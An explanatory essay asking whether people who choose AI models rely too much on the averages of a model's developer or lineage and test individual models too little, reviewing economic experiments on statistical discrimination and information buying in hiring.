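# Judging AI models by their family: does it lead to too little testing and wrong rankings?

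## Group averages and individual tests

People who choose or regulate AI models usually know who built a new model and how well its developer's other models have done, and they use this to guess how good the new one is. For example, suppose a company wants a model to draft insurance letters, and a lab whose earlier models placed in the middle of most rankings releases a new one. The company could test it on thirty sample letters, or on three thousand, or it could skip testing and assume the model is about as good as the lab's others. That assumption takes no work and will usually be roughly right, but the company will underrate the model if it is the lab's first excellent one.

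Employers have the same problem with job applicants, and economists have studied it since the 1970s. In a hiring experiment, Coffman, Kostyshak and Saygin's *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (2025) found that people bought too little of the cheap information available about each candidate and relied on group averages, which hurt strong candidates from weaker groups. Finding out whether evaluators treat AI models the same way first requires a standard for how much they should rely on the group average and how much testing is enough.

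### What counts as a family

Much of the public evidence about models comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU-Pro, for instance, is a long multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, and a model's score is the share of questions it gets right. Leaderboards rank models by such scores, and some pool many benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI combines them into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It gives a model a value only once that model has results on at least four benchmarks, however much Epoch knows about related models.

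"Model family" can mean a set of models from one developer, such as Anthropic's Claude models or OpenAI's GPT models. It can also mean models descended from the same trained network, like the many that outsiders have made by further training Alibaba's openly released Qwen models. Or it can mean models that share an architecture, such as mixture-of-experts models, in which only some parts of the network run for any given piece of text. DeepSeek and Alibaba both build large models this way.

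A model can belong to several families, depending on whether evaluators group models by developer, lineage or architecture. In early 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which it had made by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on text from its own R1 model. The developer is DeepSeek, but the lineage is Qwen, and the architecture differs from R1's because only R1 is a mixture-of-experts model. An evaluator who wants the "family average" for this model could use any of several averages, and has no reason to expect them to be the same.

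A developer's name helps predict how well a model will score, but models from the same developer still vary widely. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They divided the differences in score into parts associated with training compute (the amount of calculation spent on training), release period and developer, plus a remainder specific to each model. The developer accounted for 14% to 34% of the differences, depending on which models they included, and the remainder for 32% to 47%. Among the ten main developers, a model at the 90th percentile turned compute into score 41 times more efficiently than one at the 10th, even after adjusting for developer and release period.

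### True averages and false ones

Economists call it statistical discrimination when someone judges a member of a group partly by the group's average because they can't observe the member's ability directly. It doesn't require any dislike of the group. In *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, Aigner and Cain (1977) describe a simple model in which an employer sees an applicant's test score and group, and bases pay on the best estimate of ability from both. They assumed that employers estimate the group averages correctly, because an employer who kept overrating one group would overpay its members and lose out to competitors who didn't.

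Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) dispute that assumption in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*. In their experiment, participants acting as employers saw profiles of 20 workers and named the highest wage they would pay each one. The profiles gave country, gender and age but not how well the worker had done on the task, which was to answer a set of questions. Employers offered Americans less than Indians, although the two groups had performed equally well. When the researchers asked employers what they expected, they expected Americans to do much worse. Someone who assumed these beliefs were accurate would have attributed the lower offers to dislike of Americans. Once the researchers showed employers the true averages, their offers to ten further workers moved in the direction those averages implied.

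The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Publishing the correct average corrects a false belief about it, but when a group's average really is low, only evidence about a strong member helps that member. Bohren and colleagues also point out that false beliefs can last where decisions bring little or no feedback. The competition argument looks weak for a buyer of AI models that never tries the ones it passes over, because it never finds out what it missed.

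### How much the model's own score should count

Suppose the family average is correct. The best estimate of a new model's ability is then a blend:

estimate = w × own score + (1 − w) × family average

where

w = variance within the family / (variance within the family + error variance of the test)

This is Aigner and Cain's formula with models in place of workers. Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. The variance within the family measures how much its members truly differ, and the error variance measures how much a score would vary if the evaluator ran the test again with fresh questions. The individual weight, w, lies between 0 and 1. The formula assumes that both kinds of variation follow a bell curve and that the test's errors are random and don't favour the model.

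In an invented example, a family averages 66 points and its members typically differ from that average by 6, so the variance is 36. A short test also has a typical error of 6 points, so w is 36/(36 + 36), or 0.5. If the new model scores 78, the estimate is 72. With four times as many questions, the error variance falls from 36 to 9, w rises to 36/(36 + 9), or 0.8, and the same score gives an estimate of 75.6.

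The weight on a model's own score rises with testing because lucky and unlucky answers increasingly cancel out, leaving less luck for the family average to correct. The weight also rises with the spread within the family. If a lab's models are all much alike, a surprising score on a short test is probably a fluke and the evaluator should discount it heavily, but the score deserves more weight if the models vary as widely as Mertens and colleagues found.

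Using the rule requires a rough estimate of the test's error, which is often missing. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, criticizes evaluators for mostly reporting a single average score with no systematic account of its uncertainty, even though a model can answer the same question differently on repeated tries. NIST, the US standards agency, has published statistical methods for estimating that uncertainty and tried them on 22 leading models and three benchmarks. But someone who has only a leaderboard score can't work out w and has to guess how seriously to take the score.

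### When another test is worth its price

An evaluator should run another test when the expected gain from a better decision exceeds the test's cost. Health economists use this rule to decide which studies to fund. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* defines a study's value as the expected benefit of the decision made after seeing its data, minus the expected benefit of the best decision available now. By this definition, a test that could not change the decision has no value.

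Suppose the insurance company already uses a model that it knows to be worth 70 points. The new model's family averages 66, so without testing, the company would keep its current model. With the short test, where w is one half, the new model has to score above 74 for the blended estimate to pass 70, which has about a 17% chance of happening. In those cases, switching gains an average of about 2.3 points, so the test has an expected value of roughly 0.4 points. If a point is worth $10,000 to the company, it should pay up to about $4,000 for the test. The test with four times as many questions is worth around $7,100, less than twice as much.

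If the company's current model were worth 90 points instead, either test would have almost no value, and the company could sensibly ignore the new model. So a small number of tests doesn't by itself show under-acquisition, which means gathering fewer individual signals (pieces of evidence about one particular model) than their value and cost justify.

A false average does further damage by making the test seem less valuable. Suppose the company wrongly believes that the family averages 58. It then thinks the newcomer needs a score above 82 and has about one chance in 400 of getting it, so it values the short test at around $30. To someone with the right average, the test is still worth nearly $4,000. The company therefore skips a test that might have corrected its belief.

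The calculation can be repeated. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* applies the rule after each batch of data in a clinical trial to decide whether the next batch is worth its cost. Batches matter because one result may be too weak to change anyone's mind even when three together would.

Pilditch's software for model testing also runs tests in stages, but it stops once the range of plausible values for the estimate is narrower than a width the user has chosen. With the width set at five percentage points, the software cut 57% to 97% of the planned runs in nine trial settings and barely changed the scores. This is a good way to save money on a test someone has already decided to run, but a less good way to decide how much testing a model deserves. Five points is more precise than necessary for a model that is clearly hopeless at the job, and not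 precise enough for choosing between two models that differ by one point. The software does account for the stakes in one case. It is much slower to stop when a model succeeds on fewer than 1% of attempts, because a rare success can matter a lot.

### Why careful evaluators still get some models wrong

Under-acquisition means the evaluator gathered too little test evidence, and misranking means placing two models in the opposite order to their true performance. Either can happen without the other. An evaluator who tests nothing can still get the order right by luck, while one who runs exactly the right number of tests and combines the results perfectly with a true group average will still misrank some models, mostly the atypical ones.

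The formula necessarily pulls estimates toward the family average. If a model's true ability is 78, its family averages 66 and w is one half, its estimate will average 72, even if the test is fair. The shortfall is (1 − w) times the gap between the model's true ability and its family's average, so it is largest for models furthest above that average. This can leave a strong model ranked below a weaker one from a better family. Aigner and Cain called such errors within a group inevitable.

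In a well-known baseball example, estimates could be checked against later results. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, took the batting averages of 18 players after 45 turns at bat and pulled each one towards the average of all 18, much as the blending rule does. For 15 of the players, the adjusted average was closer than the raw one to their average for the rest of the season, and the total squared error fell by more than two thirds. One of the three exceptions was Roberto Clemente, whom they had included because he was unusually good. He started at .400, his adjusted average was .290, and he hit .346 for the rest of the season. Efron and Morris then tried capping how far the method could move any one player's estimate. A tight cap brought Clemente's estimate to .351 but lost some of the accuracy gained across the group.

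Unequal testing can also change the order of models within a family. If an evaluator tests every member equally, blending moves all their scores towards the same point by the same fraction, so their order doesn't change. In a second example, Efron and Morris estimated rates of toxoplasmosis, an infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador, with much better data for some cities than for others. The city with the highest raw rate also had the least reliable figure, and it dropped to twelfth after adjustment. A barely tested model with a very high score would drop in the same way, and this would be right given the available evidence, even if the model really were that good.

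Showing that evaluators test too little therefore requires evidence that they skipped tests worth more than the resources needed to run them, which a count of misranked models can't provide.

### An average of old models is a poor forecast

The discussion so far has assumed that a new member should be expected to perform at its family's average. That may be reasonable in hiring, but AI models improve fast, and an average over a lab's past releases describes models that are generally older than the one being tested.

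Suppose a lab's last four models, released six months apart, scored 50, 55, 60 and 65. Their average is 57.5, but the trend points to 70 for the next model. If the new model's true score is 70, the average understates it by 12.5 points, and a test with w = 0.5 removes only half of that error. The average correctly summarizes the old models, but it is a poor estimate for the new one because scores have been rising.

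AI models have improved quickly enough for this to matter. Epoch AI scaled its index so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of task a model could complete. Mertens and colleagues found that industry-wide progress cut the compute needed for a given MMLU-Pro score by a factor of 7.5 over the period they studied. They gave each developer one fixed effect for the whole period, so a lab that improved relative to its rivals appears in their results to have some unusually good models. Part of the variation they attribute to individual models may therefore come from labs changing over time.

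The latest member is usually a better guide than the average, but it is a single model with its own quirks. A trend line uses more of the record but can still mislead, for instance when the next release is a small, cheap model that the lab never meant to beat its predecessor. The sensible approach is probably to use the lab's record to predict the score of a model of this date and size, and to use that prediction in the formula instead of the family average. The spread of past models' scores around their predicted scores then replaces the variance within the family. If the predictions are good, that spread is small and the evaluator can rely more on the family.

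Average differences between labs also become outdated. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, scores in language, reasoning, coding and mathematics rose in 2025 while the gap between the top models shrank, and the gap between the best American and Chinese models almost closed. An evaluator who still relies on older averages would mark down a new Chinese model because of a difference that has mostly disappeared.

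## The hiring experiment

Coffman and colleagues designed a hiring task in which they could calculate what a skipped test would have been worth, which real employers rarely know. They set the reliability and cost of each piece of evidence and the payment for a correct decision. They also told evaluators each group's true average, so nobody had to guess it.

### Candidates, evaluators and signals

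In June 2022 the researchers paid 200 people on Prolific, a website that recruits participants for online studies, to take a ten-question maths and science test. People who scored in the top half counted as "above the bar". The researchers used these test-takers to build four pools of 50 candidates, each with 25 men and 25 women. In the two equal pools, the same share of men and women were above the bar, 60% in one pool and 40% in the other. In the two unequal pools, 60% of one sex and 40% of the other were above the bar, with men ahead in one pool and women in the other.

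In March 2023, 3,200 other Prolific users acted as evaluators. Each judged five candidates from a single pool, for 16,000 judgements in all. Evaluators saw pie charts of how many men and women in their pool were above the bar, and the same figures stayed available on every page. Before starting, they had to correctly answer seven questions about the instructions. A candidate's profile gave the person's sex and four preferences, such as lions or tigers, that were almost unrelated to test performance. The evaluator estimated the chance that the candidate was above the bar and later gave a yes-or-no verdict, then moved on to the next candidate without feedback.

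An evaluator could see up to five signals about the candidate between the estimate and the verdict. A computer randomly generated each signal as a plus or a minus, with a 75% chance of a plus for a candidate above the bar and a 25% chance for a candidate below it. Evaluators gave a new estimate after every signal.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of the evaluators to an optional group, which paid 5 cents for each signal and could stop at any time. The rest formed a compulsory group, which had to view all five signals for free. To keep the optional group from skipping signals just to finish early, the researchers gave evaluators a small chore for each signal they skipped. They had to say whether a random number was above or below 50 and then drag a slider to that number.

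Everyone received $3.50 for taking part. One evaluator in ten also received a bonus based on one of their five verdicts, picked at random. A correct verdict paid $7 and a wrong one 50 cents, minus the price of any signals the evaluator had bought for that candidate. These evaluators could earn another dollar if one of their estimates, also picked at random, was close to the correct probability.

### What a signal was worth

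Suppose 60% of a candidate's group is above the bar. An evaluator who buys no information about the candidate does best by passing them, and will be right 60% of the time.

Now suppose the evaluator buys one signal. Out of 100 such candidates, 60 are above the bar, and 45 of those produce a plus. The other 40 are below the bar, and 10 of those produce a plus. So 45 of the 55 candidates with a plus are above the bar, or 82%, compared with 15 of the 45 candidates with a minus, or 33%. The evaluator should therefore accept after a plus and reject after a minus, and will be right 75% of the time. A correct verdict pays $6.50 more than a wrong one, so the extra 15 percentage points of accuracy add about 98 cents to the expected bonus, and the signal costs 5 cents. The gain is the same for a group with 40% above the bar, except that the best verdict without a signal is to reject.

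Later signals are harder to value because they may matter only in combination. If the first signal for this candidate is a plus, a minus would bring the chance back to 60% and the evaluator would still pass them, so it would take two minuses in a row to change the verdict. At these prices, the best policy is to keep buying until three signals agree, because the remaining signals can't reverse the result after that. An ideal buyer would buy 3.8 signals on average and be right 90% of the time, as often as someone who views all five and goes with the majority. Coffman and colleagues likewise calculate that an ideal buyer would never stop before the third signal.

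The number of signals also affects which candidates an evaluator gets wrong. Typical candidates are on the same side of the bar as most of their group, and atypical ones are on the other side. If evaluators made perfect use of a fixed number of signals, their accuracy would be:

| Signals viewed | All candidates | Typical candidates | Atypical candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% | 0% |
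| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 79% | 94% | 56% |
| 3 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 4 | 86% | 95% | 74% |
| 5 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

An evaluator who buys no signals and relies on the group average gets every atypical candidate wrong. One signal outweighs the average. With more signals, the average decides only when they split evenly, which is why evaluators judge atypical candidates less accurately with two signals than with one.

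Under the blending rule for test scores, even a perfect evaluator underrates the strongest members of a weak group. But in the hiring experiment, the group averages are close to 50% and the verdict is yes or no, so an evaluator with five signals has no good reason to do worse on atypical candidates. If the compulsory group does worse on them, it must be misusing the evidence.

### How many signals evaluators bought

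The optional group bought 2.3 signals per candidate on average, with a median of 2. They bought none at all in a quarter of cases and fewer than three in 54%. The sample sizes that Coffman and colleagues report for each stage of buying reveal the full distribution, which can be set beside that of the ideal buyer:

| Signals bought | Optional group | Ideal buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0% |
| 1 | 12% | 0% |
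| 2 | 18% | 0% |
| 3 | 17% | 44% |
| 4 | 9% | 35% |
| 5 | 20% | 21% |

The 54% figure makes the shortfall look somewhat worse than it was. An evaluator who stopped after two signals that agreed with each other and with the group average gave up only about 2.5 cents of expected bonus. The larger losses came in the 37% of cases where evaluators bought one signal or none.

The researchers also calculated how much the next signal would have been worth when each evaluator stopped, using the evaluator's latest estimate of the candidate's chances. It would have been worth more than 50 cents in about half of the cases and more than a dollar in a third. So evaluators were passing up money even if their beliefs about the candidate were correct.

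Some participants may not have been paying attention. Of the 1,594 people in the optional group, 170 (11%) never bought a signal for anyone, and they account for 43% of the cases with no signals. The researchers cite other work finding that a similar share of Prolific participants, 11% to 12%, choose options plainly worse than an available alternative. But the people who bought at least one signal during the study still bought none for 16% of their candidates, and they averaged 2.6 signals, well short of 3.8.

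Practice helped a little, as evaluators bought an average of 1.7 signals for their first candidate and about 2.5 for each of the other four. The researchers suspect that evaluators underestimated how tedious the chore for skipped signals would be until they had done it.

Skipping signals didn't save time either, because the chores made the optional group take about three minutes longer on average than the compulsory group. The optional group also earned less from their verdicts, even when the researchers charged both groups 5 cents per signal in the calculation.

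### How the other group's average affected verdicts

Each candidate either was or wasn't above a fixed bar, and evaluators didn't have to choose between candidates. If 60% of the women in a pool are above the bar, an evaluator judging a woman from that pool gains nothing from knowing how the men did. Coffman and colleagues call the gap between a candidate's group and the other group "relative advantage". It is 20 percentage points for a woman in the pool where 60% of women and 40% of men are above the bar, and zero in either pool where the two shares are equal.

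This gap influenced evaluators anyway. Before seeing any signals, they rated candidates from a 60% group about 3 points higher when the other group was at 40% than when it was also at 60%. They rated candidates from a 40% group about 2 points lower when the other group was stronger. Women gained from being in the stronger group at least as much as men did. Overall, the researchers found no bias by sex, and the average first estimate was 54% for both men and women.

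Coffman and colleagues attribute this pattern to stereotyping, in the sense that people exaggerate whatever distinguishes one group from another, so a fairly strong group seems very strong next to a weak one. An earlier experiment found the same exaggeration with abstract coloured groups. Evaluators can't have produced the pattern by confusing a group's average with that of the whole pool. Half of all candidates are above the bar in the pool where women lead, compared with 60% in the stronger equal pool, so anyone relying on the overall figure would rate a woman lower in the unequal pool.

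The effect on final verdicts was larger. When signals were optional, evaluators passed 67% of candidates from a 60% group if the other group was weaker, and 61% if the two were equal. They passed 40% of candidates from a 40% group if the other group was stronger, and 46% if the two were equal. The ideal buyer would have passed 58% of candidates from a 60% group and 42% from a 40% group. So evaluators were too generous to 40% groups when the two groups were equal, and comparison with a stronger group brought the pass rate closer to the ideal. But they could still have passed the wrong candidates within a group.

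In the compulsory group, relative advantage had no detectable effect on final verdicts.

Most of the effect in the optional group came from evaluators who bought no signals. A 20-point relative advantage raised their first estimates by about 6 points, compared with about 3 for evaluators who went on to buy a signal. In final verdicts, it raised a candidate's chance of passing by 16 points among evaluators who bought nothing. Among those who bought a signal, the increase was less than 2 points, which could easily be chance. Based on these figures, the quarter of cases in which evaluators bought no signals accounts for roughly three quarters of the effect.

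These evaluators chose not to buy signals, so they may have differed from the others in ways that signals wouldn't have fixed. The compulsory group is better evidence that signals would have helped. The researchers assigned people to it at random, so it would have included people like these.

Differences between the groups also affected when evaluators stopped buying signals. In unequal pools, they were 5 percentage points less likely to buy a second signal if the first agreed with the group average than if it disagreed. In equal pools, the difference was about 1 point. Evaluators also needed less evidence to approve candidates from the stronger group, and more to reject them, than they did for similar candidates in an equal pool.

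Finally, evaluators interpreted the same signals differently depending on whether the other group of candidates was stronger or weaker. The researchers studied this in the compulsory group, where nobody could choose how much to see, by comparing evaluators who had started from the same estimate. After a plus for a candidate from a 40% group, estimates were about 2 points lower if the other group was stronger. After two minuses for a candidate from a 60% group, estimates were 3.6 points higher if the other group was weaker. When early signals agreed with the group average, the other group's strength made no clear difference.

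A perfect reasoner would show none of these gaps, but they are small compared with the effect of the signals. In the weaker equal pool, an evaluator who had seen only minuses gave an estimate 47 points lower than one who had seen only pluses, so a bias of 2 or 3 points rarely changes a verdict once the evaluator has seen all five signals.

### Who lost out

The compulsory group got 84% of verdicts right and the optional group 76%. Since perfect use of five signals would give 90%, evaluators lost about 6 points by using the evidence badly and another 8 when they could choose how much of it to see.

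Unequal pools didn't lower accuracy overall. They made evaluators more accurate on typical candidates and less accurate on atypical ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The March 2024 version of the paper by Coffman and colleagues gives the share of atypical candidates that evaluators judged correctly:

| Atypical candidates | Optional, unequal pools | Optional, equal pools | Compulsory, unequal pools | Compulsory, equal pools |
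|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the bar, from a 40% group | 69% | 74% | 81% | 84% |
| Below the bar, from a 60% group | 61% | 69% | 81% | 85% |

Between the worst conditions and the best, the researchers report a gap of 16 points for strong candidates from weaker groups and 25 points for weak candidates from stronger groups. (The rounded figures in the table give 15 and 24.)

Weak members of strong groups therefore gained more from these mistakes than strong members of weak groups lost. When signals were optional and the pools unequal, evaluators passed 39% of the stronger group's below-the-bar candidates. An employer hiring this way would miss some good people and hire many poor ones because their group had a good record.

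The published percentages also give rough figures for typical candidates. The compulsory group judged about 85% of typical candidates and 83% of atypical ones correctly. In the optional group the figures were about 81% and 68%. So letting evaluators choose how much to see lowered accuracy by around 4 points for typical candidates and around 15 for atypical ones. Evaluators who used five signals perfectly would also be almost equally accurate on both types, but more accurate overall than the compulsory group was.

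The researchers also roughly calculate what might happen over time. In their example, an employer starts with accurate averages of 60% for men and 40% for women, and passes candidates at about the rates their estimates imply, which are 65% and 40%. If on-the-job performance is hard to observe, the employer might take those pass rates as the new averages. The supposed gap would then grow from 20 points to 25, and the next round of judgements would start from there. The researchers call this speculative, and the experiment couldn't test it because it gave evaluators fixed averages and no feedback between candidates.

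### Did evaluators really buy too few?

Evaluators bought too few signals about candidates in general, and this hurt atypical candidates most because evaluators relied on the group average instead. The number of signals bought didn't differ significantly between the four pools, so whether there was a gap between men and women didn't affect how many people bought. This doesn't support explaining the losses by what economists call attention discrimination, where evaluators look less closely at some groups than at others.

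Risk aversion is also an unlikely explanation. Buying the first signal lowers both possible payments by 5 cents but raises the chance of the larger one from 60% to 75%, so a risk-averse person has good reason to buy it.

The evidence also doesn't suggest widespread confusion. Evaluators moved their estimates in the right direction after 92% of signals, and 97% of final verdicts were consistent with the evaluator's last estimate. The main results barely changed when the researchers left out the fastest and slowest 5% of participants, or everyone's first candidate.

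Mental effort is harder to dismiss as a reason for skipping signals. The chore for skipped signals took time but hardly any thought, whereas evaluators who saw a signal had to work out a new probability. Coffman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure this mental effort and so can't fully rule out that evaluators behaved sensibly.

The bonus scheme makes that possibility more serious. Only one evaluator in ten received a bonus, and it depended on just one of the five candidates, so the 98-cent gain from a first signal was worth about 2 cents when the evaluator was deciding whether to buy it. The expected price fell in the same proportion, to a tenth of a cent, so the signal was still as good a bargain financially. But the effort didn't fall, because the evaluator had to think about every signal whether or not a bonus followed. An evaluator who bought no signals for any of the five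 candidates gave up about 17 cents of expected pay compared with the ideal buyer, and could reasonably decide that this wasn't worth up to 25 rounds of estimating probabilities.

If that is what happened, evaluators bought too few signals for an employer who needs correct verdicts, though perhaps not for themselves. The same conflict exists wherever the person deciding how much to test doesn't bear the consequences of a wrong decision. The experiment can't separate this from the researchers' other explanation, that people underestimate how much a signal would help them. Raising the bonus would be one way to find out, since it should reduce skipping if effort is the reason but might do little if people misjudge how useful signals are.

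The group averages were also unusually good. They were exact, free and always on the page, while evidence about the individual came in pieces and cost money. This may have encouraged evaluators to rely on the averages. But evaluators could not act on a false average, whereas the employers in Bohren and colleagues' study did so when they underrated Americans. If the averages were false, people who skipped the evidence would make additional mistakes that this experiment doesn't measure.

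The task also differed from real hiring in that any number of candidates could pass. The researchers suggest that evaluators may have carried over a habit of comparing candidates from situations where places are scarce and comparison is sensible. They didn't test this, and their participants weren't professional recruiters.

The results on relative advantage weren't the study's original focus. Coffman, Kostyshak and Saygin (2023) publicly registered a plan for *Endogenous Information Acquisition in Candidate Evaluation* before the study began. Its main question is whether evaluators treat men and women differently. The plan includes the four pools, the planned 3,200 participants, the accuracy of verdicts and the number of signals bought, but not the effect of the other group's average. The findings on accuracy and buying are therefore somewhat less likely to be patterns that the researchers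 noticed afterwards and built the paper around. Still, the effect of relative advantage is statistically strong and appears for both men and women.

The main results in the March 2024 version match those in the August 2025 revision, which adds further checks, including one on whether different starting beliefs could explain how evaluators interpreted signals. The only discrepancy is a trivial one between the optional group's error rate of 25% in the introduction and its accuracy of 76% in the results section. Saygin's university lists the study by Coffman and colleagues as a working paper.

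### Making the evidence compulsory

As a remedy, Coffman and colleagues propose requiring evaluators to obtain a certain amount of information about every candidate before deciding. In their experiment, this raised accuracy by 8 points and removed the detectable effect of relative advantage on verdicts. In unequal pools, evaluators became 12 points more likely to judge strong candidates from the weaker group correctly and 20 points more likely to reject weak candidates from the stronger group.

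Requiring five signals also cost little here. Five is about 1.2 more than the ideal buyer would need on average, which wastes around 6 cents per candidate at the optional group's prices. With expensive tests, a fixed requirement could waste much more, because it applies even when the answer is already clear. Requiring evaluators to continue until three signals agree would give the same accuracy with fewer signals.

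The researchers tested only a requirement to see all five signals, so they don't know how well a smaller minimum would work. The arithmetic suggests that requiring even one signal could help a lot, since evaluators could no longer rely on the group average alone. But evaluators who would otherwise have bought no signals might not use that one well.

Requiring evaluators to see all the evidence also didn't stop them from misusing it. Evaluators who saw all five signals still scored 6 points lower than a simple majority count of the signals would have, and they judged atypical candidates correctly about 3 points less often in unequal pools than in equal ones. An employer could remove most of this loss by following the majority of the signals.

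The compulsory group also had to stop after each signal and state a new estimate, which may have made the signals harder to ignore. A manager who receives a compulsory report but doesn't read it might gain nothing.

In the 2024 version, Coffman and colleagues also remarked that making information cheaper might work less well than requiring it. This is relevant to AI models because many tests of them are also cheap. The 2025 version omits the remark, which is consistent with the results: people gave a quarter of their verdicts without buying a signal that cost 5 cents and was worth about 98. But the researchers never varied the price, so they have no direct evidence on how many more signals people would have bought if it were lower.

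## Other experiments on who gets a closer look

Evaluators in the hiring experiment bought too few signals about candidates from every group, which hurt atypical candidates most. People judging AI models could make the same mistake. They could also test some families much more thoroughly than others, or test every family equally and then misread the results because of who built the model. Requiring the same tests for every model would fix unequal testing but wouldn't stop anyone from misreading a result, so it matters which problem evaluators have. Economists have found evidence of all three problems in experiments where people judge other people.

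### Which applicants people look up

To find out whether people look less closely at some groups, researchers have to observe what people look at as well as what they decide. Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2014), in *Attention Discrimination*, did this by answering real advertisements as invented applicants and putting each applicant's details behind a link. Each link contained a hidden number identifying the recipient, so the researchers could tell who had clicked.

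Researchers first emailed landlords about 1,800 apartments advertised in the Czech Republic in 2009 and 2010, using a typical Czech, Vietnamese or Roma name for the applicant. When the email gave only the name, landlords invited 78% of Czech applicants to a viewing and 41% of minority applicants. Other emails linked to a personal website with five boxes, which landlords had to open one at a time to see the applicant's education, job, age, marital status and smoking habits. Landlords visited the website for 41% of minority applicants and 33% of Czech ones. On average they uncovered 1.75 facts about a minority applicant and 1.29 about a Czech one.

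Employers were less curious about one minority but not the other. In 2012 the researchers used the same names to apply for 274 Czech jobs in administration, sales and customer service. Employers opened 63% of the résumés with a Czech name, 47% of those with a Vietnamese name and 66% of those with a Roma name. The researchers had expected the Roma rate to fall between the other two, because the Roma applicant's invitation rate did.

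The evidence from Germany is stronger. In 2013 the researchers answered 745 job advertisements there under German or Turkish names. The résumé link led to a fake server error, and they recorded how hard employers tried to get past it. Employers clicked at least once for 81% of German names and 75% of Turkish ones. They wrote back to request the résumé for 31% of German names but only 19% of Turkish ones, so the name made more difference when looking took more effort. Employers also wrote back less often (18%, compared with 27%) when the applicant mentioned having looked for work for a year and a half. Any early bad sign, possibly including a lab's poor reputation, may therefore make people pay less attention to later evidence.

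### Picking the best and rejecting the worst

Bartoš and colleagues think landlords and employers behaved differently because employers are much more selective. A closer look is most likely to change the decision when the average for an applicant's group is close to the cutoff. An employer who interviews one applicant in eleven expects to reject nearly everyone, and reading a résumé closely is least likely to change that when the applicant's group has a low average. A landlord who accepts most people can invite someone from a well-regarded group without checking, and has more reason to check applicants from a group with a worse reputation. The researchers call the employer's market "cherry-picking" and the landlord's "lemon-dropping".

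The same arithmetic applies to the insurance company in the earlier example, which gains $10,000 from each extra point of model quality. Suppose its current model has a quality of 70 points, and it is considering new models from two families that average 66 and 62. If the spread within each family and the test's error are each still 6 points, the short test is worth about $4,000 for a model from the stronger family and about $500 for one from the weaker family. If the current model's quality is 58 instead, the company would switch to either new model even without a test, and the test is worth about $500 for the stronger family and $4,000 for the weaker. If the test cost $1,000, the company would be right to test only the stronger family's model in the first case and only the weaker family's in the second. Safety testing, which looks for the few unacceptable models, is more like the landlord's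 problem.

In theory, unequal attention hurts the weaker group in both kinds of market. A selective employer overlooks the group's best members, while a landlord who would otherwise accept nearly everyone looks closely enough to find reasons to reject some of them. The Czech landlords don't quite fit this description of a landlord. They invited fewer than half of the minority applicants who gave only a name, which suggests that they placed the typical minority applicant slightly below the cutoff. A closer look could then help these applicants, and it seems to have done so, since including the website link raised their invitation rate from 41% to 49%. The rate for Czech applicants fell from 78% to 72%, which could be chance.

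Landlords and employers also look for different things and may trust applicants' claims to different degrees, so selectivity might not be the whole explanation. A better test would compare more and less selective employers, but the researchers couldn't make that comparison because invitation rates were low in every part of the job market they studied.

### Seeing what sets a group apart

Equal testing wouldn't be enough if evaluators saw better results wherever they expected them. Esponda, Oprea and Yuksel (2023), in *Seeing What Is Representative*, looked for this effect in a task without real social groups. They recruited 241 people on Prolific and gave each 75 rounds. In every round, a computer drew a fictitious person with an assigned number from either an orange group, where the numbers averaged 60, or a green group, where they averaged 40. In the main version, participants learned the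 person's group and then saw the number as black dots on a grid for a quarter of a second. They estimated the number, were paid for accuracy and saw the right answer after each round.

Even in the second half of the session, estimates averaged 1.8 points too high for the orange group and 1.7 points too low for the green one. Blending the dots with the group average would cause errors that cancel out across the group, so it doesn't explain this bias. Esponda and colleagues conclude that participants saw the dots as more typical of the group than they were, and so exaggerated how the two groups differed.

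Two changes to the experiment left participants with no detectable bias. One was to show them only one group, without their knowing another existed. The other was to show them the dots before telling them the group, though this took some practice to work. The first change would be hard to copy outside a laboratory because real evaluators usually know about other groups, but it is often easy to hide the group until someone has read the evidence.

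The published estimates imply that participants' estimates for an orange and a green person with the same number of dots differed by about 7 points. Half of that gap came from the bias, which could have been removed without reducing accuracy. The total gap still looked reasonable because a perfect blend of dots and group averages would have produced a gap of about 9 points. Participants also gave the group average less than half the weight it deserved, which narrowed the gap and hid the bias. The size of the gap between equally good members of two groups is therefore not enough to tell whether evaluators are reasoning well.

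With AI models, this bias is most likely when someone reads a model's answers and forms an impression. A benchmark score, such as 71%, makes the bias less likely but may not remove it, since evaluators in the hiring experiment interpreted even plain pluses and minuses slightly differently depending on the strength of the other group.

### Reacting too weakly to evidence

The participants who watched dots relied too much on what they saw, but Campos-Mercade and Mengel (2022), in *Non-Bayesian Statistical Discrimination*, found that their evaluators gave new evidence too little weight.

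In their laboratory experiment, 320 participants played workers and employers. Workers belonged to a green or red group, and green workers had higher ability on average. Workers could pay to try for a qualification. Low-ability workers never got it, medium-ability workers got it 80% of the time and high-ability workers always did.

This could make a qualified red worker the better choice. Each session had 4 high-ability, 6 medium-ability and 2 low-ability green workers, and 4 red workers at each level. The red group was weaker mainly because it had more low-ability workers, and they couldn't qualify. If everyone who could qualify tried to, about 45% of qualified green workers would have high ability, compared with 56% of qualified red workers.

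The researchers chose the rounds so that an employer who reasoned this way would pick the red worker half the time when both workers had qualified, but employers did so only 23% of the time. Even in rounds where the red worker was the better bet, they picked that worker only 38% of the time, and they didn't improve over 60 rounds. The red workers seem to have noticed, since those with high ability tried for the qualification 73% of the time, compared with 95% for equally able green workers.

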